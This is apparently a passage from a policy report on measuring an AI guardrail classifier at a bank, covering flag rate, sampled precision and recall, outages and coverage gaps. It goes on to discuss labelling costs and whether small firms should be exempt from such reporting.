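| Outages | Two, totalling 7 hours 26 minutes; 16,000 messages passed unchecked |
| Flag rate | 2.0% (31,680 of 1,584,000 checked messages) |
| Sampled precision | 25% (250 of 1,000 flags were correct; 95% interval 22% to 28%) |
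| Sampled recall | 89% (12 misses in 20,000 unflagged messages; 95% interval 83% to 94%) |
| Harm in the app's messages | 0.8% (40 of 5,000; 95% interval 0.6% to 1.1%) |
| Labelling | One trained reader; a second rereads everything marked harmful |
| Version changes | 2.1 replaced 2.0 on October 1; September recall was 86% (79% to 91%) |
| Known gaps | Replies are unchecked; no separate error rates for Polish |

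The bank stopped about 65% of harmful messages, or roughly 7,920 of 12,140. The guardrail missed about 930, another 3,200 or so arrived through the app, and about 90 arrived during the outages. Recall is higher, at nearly nine in ten, because it leaves out the messages that arrived through the app or during the outages.

The report also shows what to fix first. Connecting the app would stop about 2,900 more harmful messages a month if recall were the same as on the website, whereas a perfect classifier on the website would stop only about 930 more. The new version of Lockgate may be slightly better than the old one, but the two intervals overlap too much for October's figures to establish this.

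Some of these rows take almost no effort to fill in. According to *Persona Guardrail*, Uber already handles each new version of its guardrail as a configuration change that colleagues review, so a list of version changes should be easy to extract. Coverage, outages and the flag rate come from ordinary logs.

Labelling is the most expensive part. At 30 seconds a message, the bank's staff would spend about 220 hours a month labelling the samples, which is more than one full-time job. A bank can afford that, but a firm with five employees can't. The best reply to this objection is to ask less of small firms. A small firm could label 200 flags in under two hours, enough to estimate precision to within about 6 percentage points, and report recall as "not measured".

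If small firms were exempt, recall would be known only for larger companies, whose customers may write quite differently. The exemption would also leave out some dangerous products. The EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply only above 45 million users, and a similar cut-off for guardrails would exempt nearly every company that runs one. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Rao and colleagues, lists as an open question whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk. For guardrails it probably should, since a recall estimate matters more for a small clinic's chatbot that answers questions about overdoses than for a large furniture retailer's. The clinic is also less able to pay for an estimate. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments fund independent monitoring, and labelling for small, high-risk products would be a good use of that money.
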